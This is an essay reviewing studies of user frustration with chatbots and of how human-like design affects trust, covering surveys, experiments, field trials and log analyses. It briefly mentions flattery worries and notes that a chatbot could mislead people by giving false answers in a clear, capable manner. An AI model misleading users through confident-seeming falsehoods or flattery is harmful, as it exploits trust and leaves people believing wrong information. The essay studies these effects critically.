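*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people's opinion of a model depends on what they have heard about it. Each of 162 online workers used one of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5) or three Anthropic models (Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4). They first read a page introducing a model, with scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third read about the model they would use, a third about a better one from the same company, and a third about a worse one. So someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5. The workers then used their assigned model to help them recreate a picture, write a message for a job application and make up funny phrases from sets of letters.

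Before the tasks, people who expected a better model than the one they would get rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while those who expected a worse one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed after the tasks but did not close. The quality of the finished work depended on the actual model, with no detectable effect from how the model had been described.

Morabito and colleagues looked at why people's ratings changed. For each standard deviation higher people scored on whether the model had met their expectations, their ratings rose by about half a standard deviation more (0.47 for usefulness and ease of use, 0.50 for intelligence). Ratings also rose more among people who grew more confident in working with the model (0.47 and 0.36). The change in ratings had almost no link to the quality of the work (−0.01 and 0.11, neither significant).

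The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. Expectations and ratings are both opinions from the same person, so we would expect them to correlate. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades correlated only weakly with those of human raters (0.30), who agreed no better with each other. Such noise weakens the grades' correlation with any other measure. But the grades were higher when people used better models, so they were not all noise.

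The result from Morabito and colleagues is a reason to be careful with frustration scores, although they did not measure frustration. Suppose two insurance offices install the same chatbot, which answers eight questions in ten correctly. One manager tells the clerks that it is nearly always right, and the other warns them that it is wrong half the time. If frustration depends on the gap between expectation and result, the first office will report more of it. But the first office could also report less, because a good reputation may make users more forgiving. In their study, people who thought they had a better model lowered their ratings but still finished with higher ones than people who thought they had a worse model.

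A frustration score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what people expected. For example, the researchers may have raised the software students' expectations of ChatGPT. Comparisons over time have the same problem. If people were as frustrated in 2026 as in 2023, the models could still have improved a great deal while expectations rose just as fast. Researchers could separate changes in the models from changes in expectations by asking people what they expect before they start.

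### What goes wrong

Martinez Montes and Khojah surveyed 62 software engineers, 35 in industry and 27 in universities. The main trigger of frustration was wrong answers, such as code that would not run, invented software packages and references that did not exist. A single mistake was often only annoying or disappointing, but engineers became frustrated when it persisted after they had corrected the model or reworded the question. One participant complained that after several corrections "it decided to reiterate the same wrong response".

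The next most common cause of frustration was an answer that missed the point of the question, often because the model lacked the context of a specialised project. Engineers also disliked answers that did not suit their preferences, such as half a page of text when one sentence would do. These problems recur with every answer, and code that ignores a team's standards may need so much rewriting that it is useless. Some engineers were frustrated that the model could not do certain tasks, such as formatting a complicated table.

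Of the emotions the engineers described after getting a wrong answer, 54.6 percent were frustration or feelings that can develop into it, such as annoyance. Another 27.8 percent were closer to sadness, including disappointment and guilt. Angry engineers mostly blamed the model, while disappointed or guilty ones tended to blame themselves for writing a bad prompt. Those who had expected little were often indifferent.

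The survey can't show how common frustration is, because it asked people to recall frustrating moments. The researchers recruited respondents through social media, personal invitations and conferences, so people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Recruitment took place in 2024, so the responses concern models from that year or earlier.

*Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) collected users' own conversations. Participants picked out answers that had disappointed them from the past 30 days of their ChatGPT history. After unsuitable data was removed, 377 answers from 94 people remained, all written by GPT-3.5. Participants rated their dissatisfaction from 1 to 10 and could give several reasons for each answer.

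| Reason for dissatisfaction | Share of all reasons | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood what the user wanted | 32% | 5.6 |
| Too general or unoriginal | 20% | 5.1 |
| Poor format, length or tone | 20% | 6.1 |
| Inaccurate or inconsistent | 16% | 6.5 |
| Reasoning hard to follow | 5% | 4.8 |
| Refused to answer | 5% | 6.4 |
| Harmful or biased | 1% | 6.3 |

Misunderstandings were twice as common as inaccuracies, but people minded inaccuracies more. This may explain why the engineers, who were asked about moments of frustration rather than every disappointing answer, put wrong answers first. But most of the differences in severity could be due to chance. The only clear difference is between inaccurate answers and answers that were too general.

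Participants received £0.75 for each extra disappointing answer from a conversation, so the total doesn't measure how often ChatGPT disappointed people. The proportions have probably changed, since current models make fewer factual mistakes than GPT-3.5. Kim and colleagues expected complaints about accuracy to become rarer but more severe, because people would come to expect more.

### What people do about it

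Participants in Kim and colleagues' study did nothing further about a disappointing answer in about a third of cases, and some ended the conversation because of it. In the other cases, they tried to fix the answer.

| Response | Share of all responses | Average effectiveness (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the request in more detail | 38% | 6.0 |
| Point out or correct the error | 15% | 4.2 |
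| Repeat the request, or just ask for "more" | 9% | 4.0 |
| Change the task or split it up | 3% | 5.2 |
| Nothing | 34% | |

Explaining the request in more detail solved the problem 67 percent of the time. When an answer was inaccurate, people more often pointed out the error, which usually failed. This is probably because a clearer request gives the model new information, while "that's wrong" only indicates that the answer should change.

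Kim and colleagues report that 72 percent of the dissatisfaction remained unresolved, but this doesn't fit their other figures. People tried to repair 66 percent of the problems, and 58 percent of these attempts worked:

0.66 × 0.58 = 0.38

About 38 percent of the problems were therefore solved. The paper says 28 percent, but that matches the share of problems where an attempt failed (0.66 × 0.42), so the researchers may have mixed up the two. Either way, most of the problems remained unsolved.

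People who said they knew little about language models gave up more often than those who said they knew a lot (39 percent of responses compared with 31 percent). They also just repeated the request more often (15 percent compared with 6 percent), and repeating it worked less well for them, with an average rating of 2.4 compared with 5.1. More knowledgeable users may be better at judging when a request is worth repeating.

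The engineers in the later survey were more persistent. After an unexpected answer, 41 of the 62 said they usually changed the prompt, 12 gave the model feedback and two did nothing. Others switched to another model, searched the web or did the work themselves. Forty-eight said a failure did not affect their motivation to finish the task, 13 said it lowered their motivation, and one said it raised it because working out what was wrong had taught them something. Engineers can stay calm because they could do most of the work without a chatbot, unlike a customer who can cancel a policy only through one.

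Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, made a chatbot harder to use on purpose. They wanted to know whether small obstacles would make people think more about their own writing instead of copying the chatbot's. Each of 24 people wrote eight short paragraphs, one without AI, one with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4o, and six with versions that each had a different obstacle:

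- One required prompts of at least 20 words and gave back about half as many words as the user had written.
- One made users draft their own answer before it replied.
- One showed its reply only while the user held down four keys at the corners of the keyboard.
- One hid its reply again every 15 seconds.
- One replied with a single sentence at a time.
- One replied only with questions.

All six obstacles raised frustration and workload compared with the ordinary chatbot, and writing with them took longer than writing without AI. But they also strengthened people's sense that the text was their own, which averaged 2.0 on a five-point scale with the ordinary chatbot, between 3.0 and 4.3 with the obstacles, and 4.7 without AI.

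The obstacles that demanded long prompts or repeatedly hid the reply raised frustration more than three times as much as having to draft an answer first. People objected when the effort seemed pointless or out of proportion to the help they got, so effort alone doesn't explain the frustration. One participant called writing 100 words to get 50 back "not a good trade-off". The chatbot that asked questions helped people who were still working out what they thought, but it frustrated someone who already had an argument and wanted facts to support it.

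People also found ways around the obstacles. Some asked for replies short enough to remember before the text disappeared, or split a paragraph into a series of small questions. One person met the 20-word minimum by adding strings of single letters, and another pasted in text the chatbot had already written. The study was small and its tasks took only a few minutes. Everyone also used the ordinary chatbot in the same session, which may have made the obstacles seem worse by comparison.

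### Whether an apology helps

Chatbots often apologise when a user points out a mistake. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people which kind of apology they preferred. The participants read conversations between a chatbot and a woman called Alice. In one, the chatbot gave her the wrong time for a reservation because it had ignored the time zone. In another, it invented a research paper. In the third, it suggested nursing or teaching after she said she liked solving problems, and she asked whether it would have made the same suggestions to a boy.

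The chatbot then apologised in one of three ways. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry". An explanatory apology added the cause of the mistake, and an empathic one described how the mistake might have affected Alice. Each apology came with the same correction. Participants saw the apologies in pairs and chose one from each pair.

People preferred explanatory apologies overall, and the preference was clear when the error was a wrong reservation time. When the error was biased career advice, they preferred the empathic apology. The explanatory one blamed stereotypes in the training data, and some people took this as an excuse. When the error was an invented paper, people had no clear preference. Rote apologies were the least popular overall. When people did choose one, 61 percent of the reasons they gave were that it was short and direct.

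People were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the wrong reservation time than after the invented paper or the biased advice. The type of mistake did not significantly affect how angry they expected to be or how likely they were to stop using the chatbot.

The experiment can't show that apologies reduce frustration or restore trust, because every conversation included an apology, with no comparison, and participants were choosing on Alice's behalf. The correction always worked and Alice always thanked the chatbot, but in real use the next answer may be wrong too. Two of the engineers surveyed by Martinez Montes and Khojah were frustrated by a model that apologised every time they corrected it. During a long debugging session, each apology gives users more to read before they find out whether the program works.

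### Customers who arrive angry

Many customers are already angry about a late delivery or a wrong bill when they start using a chatbot. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) studied how these customers react to a chatbot with a name and a face. Its data and experiments predate ChatGPT.

The researchers began with records from a mobile phone company in one European country. Between September 2016 and August 2017, customers had 461,689 sessions with its chatbot, which appeared as a cartoon of a young woman and had a profile page listing her likes and dislikes. Every customer saw the same cartoon, so the researchers couldn't compare it with a plainer design. Instead, they counted how often customers used the chatbot's name, as a sign of treating it like a person, and measured anger with a word list.

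Among customers who used no angry words, using the name was not significantly linked to satisfaction. Among angry customers, those who used the name more were less satisfied. This evidence is weak because only 7.5 percent of sessions had a satisfaction rating, although the researchers tried to correct for that. Customers rarely used the name, and some angry ones may have used it sarcastically. The chatbot may have caused some of the anger by misunderstanding customers.

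The researchers therefore ran four experiments in which people imagined being a customer. In the first, a new camera had arrived broken, and the replacement would come too late for a trip. Half the participants read a version meant to make them angry, in which the original delivery had also been late and customer service had passed them from one person to another. All participants then used a scripted chatbot with menus, called either the "Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", which had a face and wrote in the first person. The chatbot ended by saying that a representative would be in touch, which left the problem unsolved.

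The table shows the main results. Satisfaction is out of 5, and the other outcomes are out of 7.

| Customers | Outcome | Plain chatbot | Human-like chatbot | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | Satisfaction | 2.58 | 2.09 | Yes |
| Neutral | Satisfaction | 3.16 | 3.44 | No |
| Sad | Satisfaction | 1.90 | 2.53 | Yes |
| Angry, problem unsolved | Opinion of the company | 5.06 | 4.28 | Yes |
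| Angry | Intention to buy | 3.57 | 2.73 | Yes |
| Angry, no warning | Opinion of the company | 4.63 | 3.90 | Yes |
| Angry, warned not to expect much | Opinion of the company | 4.25 | 4.32 | No |

Jamie lowered satisfaction among angry customers by about half a star, an effect size of roughly 0.4. Sad customers, tested in a separate version of the experiment, preferred Jamie, so a bad mood alone doesn't explain the result. The neutral customers were not very calm, however. In an earlier test on other people, the neutral story scored 5.46 out of 7 for anger and the angry one 6.06. Later experiments used stories that differed more, with the neutral one scoring 3.63 and the angry one 5.46.

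Crolic and colleagues argue that giving a chatbot a name and a face makes people expect more of it, and that angry customers punish the company when it falls short. In their experiment on willingness to buy, people expected more of the humanlike chatbot, Jamie, than of the plain one (5.50 compared with 4.94 out of 7). Afterward, they rated the two chatbots' performance about equally (3.88 and 4.09). Jamie therefore fell further short of expectations for both neutral and angry customers, but only the angry ones became less willing to buy.

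Two experiments support this explanation. In one, Jamie did no detectable harm to the company's reputation among customers who got a full answer and a delivery date in time for their trip. In another, half the customers first read that the chatbot was "just a bot" and that they should not get their hopes up. Customers who read this warning expected no more of Jamie than of the plain chatbot, and their opinions of the company no longer differed between the two chatbots.

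Angry customers gave the company its highest rating, 4.63, when they had a plain chatbot and no warning. Ratings were higher with the warning for Jamie, the chatbot with a name and face, but lower with it for the plain chatbot. Removing the name and face may therefore be a better option for a company than keeping Jamie and adding the warning.

The evidence that expectations matter more to angry customers is less convincing. The researchers estimated how much of Jamie's effect on buying was explained by expectations, and found no significant difference between angry and neutral customers (0.03, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.16). Several of the main results were also only just significant, and one that depended on whether the problem was solved narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). The experiments all found effects in the same direction, but the true effect may be smaller than the table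 suggests.

Morabito and colleagues' experiment only partly retests Crolic and colleagues' work with language models. It confirms that an introduction can raise expectations and that people lower their ratings when a model falls short. But the participants were not dealing with a complaint, and the introductions described a model's abilities instead of giving it a name and a face. People who had expected too much still gave higher ratings at the end, which is compatible with Crolic and colleagues' finding that only angry customers punish a disappointing chatbot. A full retest would have angry customers use a chatbot built on a language model, and the chatbot would have a name and a face for half of them.

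Crolic and colleagues thought the effect might disappear once chatbots could do what people expected of them. This may already have happened for some problems, since language models can answer far more questions than Jamie's menus could. But a chatbot that converses perfectly may still lack the authority to issue a refund or speed up a delivery.

### Finding frustration in conversation logs

Surveys and experiments reach a few hundred people, while companies hold records of millions of conversations. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, a study from November 2026, covers about 250,000 conversations with Claude and reports some friction in 49.7 percent of them. Friction includes any difficulty or misunderstanding, even one that the user and Claude resolved, so the figure does not mean that half the users were frustrated. A question that Claude asks to clarify a vague request could count.

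The choice of conversations also affects what researchers can find. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) draws on 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. Before sampling, the researchers removed conversations that consisted only of an immediate refusal. This was reasonable, since there was little to analyse and most of these refusals were due to invalid input. But people in Kim and colleagues' study rated refusals nearly as severe as inaccuracies, so the sample may miss some frustrated users.

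Detecting how users feel is harder than detecting that something went wrong. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programs could recognise dissatisfied users from what they wrote, using the users' own reports of dissatisfaction as the check. The researchers measured precision, the share of a program's alarms that are correct, averaged over stricter and looser settings. In the English data, 17.8 percent of the labels were for dissatisfaction, so random guessing would score about 17.8 percent. The best result was up to 15 points higher, or about 33 percent, so on average roughly two alarms in three would be false.

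Comparing a message with the same user's previous one seemed to help detect frustration. This is plausible, because a curt message may be a stronger sign of frustration from someone who has been chatty than from someone who is always curt. But no such method can detect frustration that users don't write about. In Kim and colleagues' study, people took no further action on a third of their problems. If an insurance office changes its chatbot and complaints in the logs fall by half, customers may be happier, or they may be leaving sooner.

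*Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether audio helps language models detect frustration, using 30 phone calls between patients and an automated clinical service. Human listeners judged 39 of the patients' one-word replies to be frustrated. Five language models given only the transcripts found three or four of them, which is unsurprising because a written "yes" looks the same in any mood. Giving the models the audio helped little. Two Gemini models improved by 3 percentage points across all replies (interval from 1 point worse to 7.5 better), and three other models did worse with audio than with the transcript.

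*Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) reports a similar weakness in eight models that take speech as input. Seven recognised strong, acted anger, but none reported mild frustration in a voice unless the words expressed it too. In the two models whose internal workings the researchers could examine, they found traces of the frustrated tone that faded before the model answered. The voices were synthetic, and real people may sound different when they are mildly annoyed.

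## Why people see human traits in chatbots, and how that affects trust

An angry customer who swears at a chatbot is treating it as something that can take offence. In Crolic and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot with a name and a face left angry customers less satisfied than a plain one did. Companies still give chatbots names, friendly manners and small talk, partly in the hope that people will trust them more, while critics worry that people will trust them too much. Both assume that people trust a chatbot more if it seems human, which recent experiments only partly support.

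### From a human-like cue to a decision

Suppose an insurance company's chatbot answers a question about a refused claim with "I'm so sorry, that must be worrying." The sentence is a human-like cue, a design feature that encourages anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to the chatbot. The customer may conclude that the chatbot is kind or understands the problem, and may then trust its next statement, that there are 60 days to appeal, without checking the policy, which allows only 30.

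The effect can stop at any of these steps. The customer may not notice the sympathy, or may find it fake. Someone can find a chatbot kind without believing it knows insurance law, and someone who trusts it may still look up a deadline when money is at stake. So a study that measures only whether the chatbot seems human can't show that people will act on what it tells them.

*A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) identifies 19 kinds of wording that can make a program seem human, drawn from 395 examples. Some express emotion directly, as when Microsoft's Bing Chat wrote "Please don't hate me." Others imply a human life, as when Meta AI mentioned an air conditioner "that I never ended up using". The researchers looked for outputs that someone had already described as human-like or harmful, so the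 list covers what can make a chatbot seem human, but not how much each kind of wording matters.

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) tested two cues, speech and the pronoun "I", with 2,165 people in the United States who used a simulated language model. People rated the system as more human-like and its information as more accurate when it gave its answers as text with speech rather than text alone. Calling itself "I" rather than "the system" raised the rated accuracy in only one context.

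### Automatic responses and beliefs about a mind

In 1966, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum introduced ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2026) recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary knew how limited the program was but still asked to be left alone with it. In later experiments by Clifford Nass and colleagues, people were polite to computers, confided in computers that "confided" in them, and preferred computers whose personality resembled their own. Nass concluded that people automatically apply social rules to anything that behaves socially, a theory known as Computers Are Social Actors.

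Another explanation is that people infer that a chatbot has a mind, much as they do with each other. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) describe two main things that people attribute to a mind, experience (such as feeling pain) and agency (such as making plans). They argue that someone who believes a chatbot has experiences will think about it as they would about a person, so habits formed with the chatbot carry over to friends and family.

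This second account helps explain why people react differently to the same chatbot. Someone who wants company has a reason to see a mind in it. In one experiment that Guingrich and Graziano cite, people told they were likely to end up alone attributed more mind to machines. Guingrich and Graziano think wanting contact matters more than being lonely, because people who have been lonely for a long time may distrust others and avoid them.

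The accounts lead to different predictions about what happens when a company reminds people that they are talking to a program. If the response is automatic, the reminder should make little difference, since Nass's participants already knew they were using computers. If the response depends on believing that the program has a mind, the reminder should weaken it.

When people explain why a chatbot seems human or not, they mostly talk about the conversation. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat for about four minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about everyday subjects such as food. When asked to rate the chatbot, 75 percent called it conscious. But when the researchers asked what had made it seem human or not, 32 percent mentioned how the conversation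 flowed, 24 percent how well it understood their point of view, and 23 percent how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned consciousness.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that anthropomorphism comes from how a chatbot writes and responds, and that belief in its consciousness plays little part. The ratings may have suggested an idea that people would not otherwise have had. However, the open question asked what had given people the impression of talking to a human, and consciousness would be a strange answer because nobody can observe it in a chat. People may notice the flow of a conversation and infer a mind from it.

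The two accounts may also apply to different situations. Someone may thank a chatbot out of habit, while someone who has talked to a companion chatbot for months has had time to form a belief about it.

### How many users find chatbots human-like

The most recent British figures come from a December 2025 survey of 2,002 adults, reported in *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026). Respondents who used chatbots at least once a week rated how human-like the interactions typically felt. Twelve percent answered "not at all", 45 percent "slightly", 36 percent "moderately" and 5 percent "completely". About 41 percent thought of the chatbots as more male or more female, with male the more common answer.

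In the ten-country study, 68 percent of participants rated GPT-4o as somewhat or completely human-like. On a scale from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely human-like), the average was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. These figures are hard to compare with the British ones because the British survey asked about typical use rather than one short chat, and three of its four possible answers counted as at least slightly human-like.

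Enock and Margetts recruited through an online panel, whose members probably use technology more than most people. Ninety-three percent of participants had tried a language model, compared with 58 percent in a 2026 survey for the BBC. This difference matters less for the figures on human-likeness, which cover only regular users, but regular users on a survey panel may still differ from other regular users.

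The survey also gives a first hint that whether a chatbot seems human is separate from whether people trust it. Among all respondents, 63 to 71 percent trusted chatbots at least somewhat for information about elections, public services, climate change, health and the law, but only 38 percent did for personal relationships, where a human touch might seem most useful.

### Warmth, competence and trust

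An experiment from April 2026 separates the two more clearly. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) starts from a theory that people judge each other mainly on warmth and competence. The researchers instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show a minimal, medium or maximal level of each, giving nine combinations. Fifty-eight people had two exchanges with each combination and rated the chatbot after every second exchange on scales from 1 to 7.

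Another 57 people did the same with two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy means working out what someone feels, and affective empathy means sharing the feeling. A chatbot with cognitive empathy might recognise that a user is worried about an exam, while one with affective empathy would write as if it were worried too. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four topics: biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationship advice.

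The table shows how much ratings changed when each trait went from minimal to medium.

| Rating | Warmth | Competence | Affective empathy | Cognitive empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | +1.02 | Not significant | +0.46 | +0.33 |
| Similarity to the user | +0.84 | +0.71 | +0.33 | +0.32 |
| Trust | +0.54 | +1.97 | Not significant | +0.53 |
| Usefulness | +0.67 | +2.56 | Not significant | +0.75 |
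| Frustration | −0.67 | −1.95 | Not significant | −0.62 |

Most of the change came in the first step, from minimal to medium. Raising competence from medium to maximal added only 0.34 points of trust, and the same increase in warmth made no significant difference to trust or human-likeness. Raising competence all the way from minimal to maximal increased trust by 2.31 points and cut frustration by 2.16.

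In this experiment, competence raised trust in the chatbot a great deal with no detectable change in how human it seemed, which suggests that people don't trust a chatbot only because it seems human. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human but no more trustworthy. A company could therefore gain little trust by making its chatbot sound much more like a person.

Warmth raised both ratings, so seeming human might still contribute something to trust. But people also thought the warm chatbot was more competent. From minimal to maximal, warmth raised perceived competence by 0.40 points. The instructions about competence raised perceived competence by 2.97 points and trust by 2.31, which is 0.78 points of trust for each point of perceived competence. If the same rate applies to warmth:

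0.40 × 0.78 = 0.31

Warmth raised trust by 0.60 points in total, so about half of that could come from people believing that a friendly chatbot is also capable. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the instructions about competence affected trust only by changing how capable people thought the chatbot was.

The results for cognitive empathy are harder to interpret. The instructions were meant to make the chatbot seem better at understanding people, but going from minimal to maximal raised ratings of this by only 0.31 points, compared with 0.80 for perceived competence. The gains in trust and usefulness may therefore be another effect of perceived competence.

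Kadambi and colleagues also write that warmth without competence made the chatbot seem less human, and they connect this with worries about flattery. Their own test doesn't support the first claim, because the effect of warmth on human-likeness did not depend significantly on competence (p = 0.154).

The participants were 21 years old on average and mostly came from a university. Each saw all nine combinations, which makes differences easy to notice. In some combinations, the chatbot had instructions to be barely competent. Few companies would release such a chatbot, so competence probably makes less difference between real products than it does in the table. The study also measured trust only as a rating, and participants did not have to risk anything on the answers.

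Human-likeness ratings also varied by topic. People who discussed relationships or a healthy lifestyle gave the chatbot about 4.0, compared with 3.3 from those who discussed biology or history, but they did not trust it more.

Rahman and Desai's experiment also suggests that a moderate level of personality is enough. They had 150 people plan a trip with a chatbot that expressed five personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, at a low, medium or high level. The medium version scored higher than the low one on all six ratings, including trust and human-likeness. It also scored higher than the high version on intelligence and likeability, but the differences in trust and human-likeness were not significant. All five traits changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them people liked.

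### The same chatbot in six countries

In their second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested whether human-like design affects trust when people can gain or lose by trusting the chatbot. They recruited 400 people in each of six countries (Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States) and varied two sets of the chatbot's features. The first was its appearance and manner. The human-like version had a name such as Alex, a human emoji, an informal tone, and replies that varied in speed and length. The second was its social behaviour, such as showing empathy, asking friendly questions and adapting to the user's style. All participants knew they were talking to a language model.

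On the five-point scale, people rated the chatbot with both sets of features 0.386 points more human-like than the one with neither (interval 0.251 to 0.522), a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The first set alone added 0.204 points and the second 0.181, so their effects seem to add together. Neither set made the chatbot seem significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious.

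The participants then played a trust game, in which they decided how many points, up to 100, to hand over to the chatbot, which might or might not give something back. They gave almost the same amount to the most and least human-like versions (effect size 0.002). With about 600 people per version, the researchers could rule out even a small effect of 0.2. This fits the results of Kadambi and colleagues, since the extra features had not changed how competent the chatbot seemed.

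Users did send more messages to the most human-like version of the chatbot (effect size 0.25). The chatbot also wrote more, although the researchers had not told it to, so users and the chatbot may each have prompted the other to write more.

The effects behind these averages varied by country. In Brazil, human-like design increased how much people said they trusted the chatbot, saw it as a friend and were likely to use it again. In Japan, the version with the name and informal tone but no added warmth lowered all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people in Japan are familiar with human-like machines and quick to notice when one seems false. A simpler possibility is that an informal tone from a stranger seems rude in Japanese, which has separate polite forms.

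The differences between countries are less certain than the overall result. Each version had only about 100 users per country, which is too few to detect small effects reliably. The researchers also compared three versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. If the design had no effect anywhere, about five of these would be significant by chance.

The conversations were also short, typed and about harmless subjects. People asking about a lump in their body or a debt have more reason to want a sympathetic listener, and speech might affect trust more than text does, as it did in *Believing Anthropomorphism*. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and newer ones may already seem so human that adding a name and an emoji matters less.

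### Truck drivers and new users

Two field experiments have tested human-like design on people making real choices. For *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) worked with YunYou Freight, a Chinese company that matches loads with truck drivers. Its chatbot phoned 11,000 drivers to offer them work. The transcripts in the paper's online appendix look scripted, and the data are from 2022 or earlier, so the chatbot was probably an older type not built on a language model.

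In the standard call, the chatbot introduced itself as the company's dispatcher and did not mention that it was a machine. Roughly 85 percent of these drivers responded and 35 percent showed interest in the load. The researchers randomly assigned other drivers to calls in which the chatbot said at the start that it was an AI, used interjections such as "well" and "super", or used fillers such as "that, uh…". The table shows how results for these calls differed from the standard call, in percentage points.

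| Version of the call | Drivers who responded | Drivers interested in the load |
|---|---|---|
| Said it was an AI | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Interjections | +5.6 | +10.1 |
| Fillers | +7.3 | +19.7 |
| Interjections and fillers | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Both, and said it was an AI | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

Telling drivers that the caller was an AI reduced responses by about an eighth but did not reduce interest in the load, so the drivers who hung up may have been mostly those who would have refused anyway. Fillers alone raised interest more than fillers and interjections together, which suggests that more human-like speech was not always better.

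The main problem with these results is that drivers in the undisclosed calls may have taken the caller for a person. "Uh" might then work by making a false impression more convincing, and we would learn little about how people treat a machine they recognise. But among drivers who had heard that the caller was an AI, human-like speech also raised responses, by 12.9 points (last row of the table). This supports the idea that people react to social cues even when they know they are talking to a machine. Some of these drivers may still have been unsure, however, because the chatbot called itself "the dispatcher" straight after saying that it was an AI.

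Disclosure also reduced responses less when the chatbot spoke like a person, by 5.5 points instead of 11.1. A company legally required to identify its chatbot could therefore recover most of the lost responses by changing how the chatbot talks. Xu and colleagues later compared calls to 572 drivers before and after the company they studied adopted the new speech for everyone. Responses were 6.8 points higher afterward, which suggests that the effect was not just novelty, though other things may have changed in the meantime.

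According to the abstract of *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, trust is one plausible explanation for the improvement, because drivers told the human-like chatbot more about themselves. But people also talk more to someone they find pleasant or are reluctant to interrupt.

In a more recent field experiment with a language model, *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,586 new users of Agnes AI, a Singapore-based platform, to one of two personas for 18 days in December 2025. One persona was warm, empathetic and engaging, and the other was concise and neutral. Both ran on the same small model and could produce images, videos, slides and reports.

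Users with the warm persona exchanged 24.2 percent more messages with the chatbot and started 8.1 percent more sessions. They also produced 12.3 percent more files. Messages rose faster than files, so the number of files per exchange fell by about a tenth:

1.123 ÷ 1.242 = 0.90

The persona's effect depended on what users had come for. In their first session, users who opened with a task, such as making a picture, did not behave significantly differently with the two personas. Those who opened with a request for information or ideas had 15.9 percent more exchanges with the warm persona and produced 18.7 percent more files. Those who came to chat had 16.0 percent more exchanges with the warm persona but no significant increase in files, as would be expected if they only wanted company.

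After the first session, the warm persona raised the number of social sessions by 49.4 percent and the number of task sessions by 12.2 percent. The increase in social sessions amounts to few extra sessions per person, because the average user had only 1.7 sessions of any kind over the 18 days. Li and colleagues did not ask people whether they trusted the chatbot or found it human-like. They also point out that producing a file does not prove the user got what they wanted. A person who makes five versions of a picture may be enjoying the process or struggling to get one that works.

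### Whether people trust chatbots too much or tell them too much

DeVrio and colleagues summarise several harms that researchers attribute to human-like design. People may rely on a chatbot for things it can't do, reveal private information without understanding where it goes, or come to depend on the chatbot emotionally. It might also weaken their relationships with other people.

The evidence that human-like design causes excessive trust is weak for text chatbots. Trust did not increase in the trust game, and an increase would not be harmful if the chatbot deserved it. To show excessive trust, researchers would have to test whether people believe more false answers when the chatbot seems human, which none of these experiments did. The strong effect of competence in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment suggests that a chatbot could mislead people by giving a false answer clearly and capably,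 even if it had no name and expressed no sympathy.

The best evidence on whether people share private facts is the freight experiment, in which drivers revealed more to the human-like chatbot. In one transcript, a driver who doesn't want the load tells the chatbot where the truck is, where it is going and when it will arrive. This helped both sides, since the company could offer a better load later. Such openness would be more worrying if the chatbot asked about health or money.

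### Whether people become dependent

Dependence develops over time and a single conversation can't reveal much about it, so several studies have followed people for weeks. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot did not significantly affect people's social health or relationships overall. With about 90 people per group, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

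They also found that people who wanted more social contact saw Replika as more human, and that those who saw it as more human reported a greater impact on their relationships. The researchers measured impact as the distance from a neutral rating of 4. Ratings of 2 (harmful) and 6 (helpful) both count as an impact of 2, so a greater impact could be harmful or helpful. It is uncertain whether anthropomorphism caused the impact, because the researchers did not randomise how human Replika seemed, and people who give strong answers to one question may do so for all of them.

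A larger trial did vary a human-like feature, the chatbot's voice. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

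People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text, so the voice increased use by about 40 percent. In the March 2025 version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues reported that people using either voice were slightly less dependent on the chatbot than those using text. But that comparison adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which the voices themselves had increased, so the groups being compared no longer differed only by chance. A revised abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

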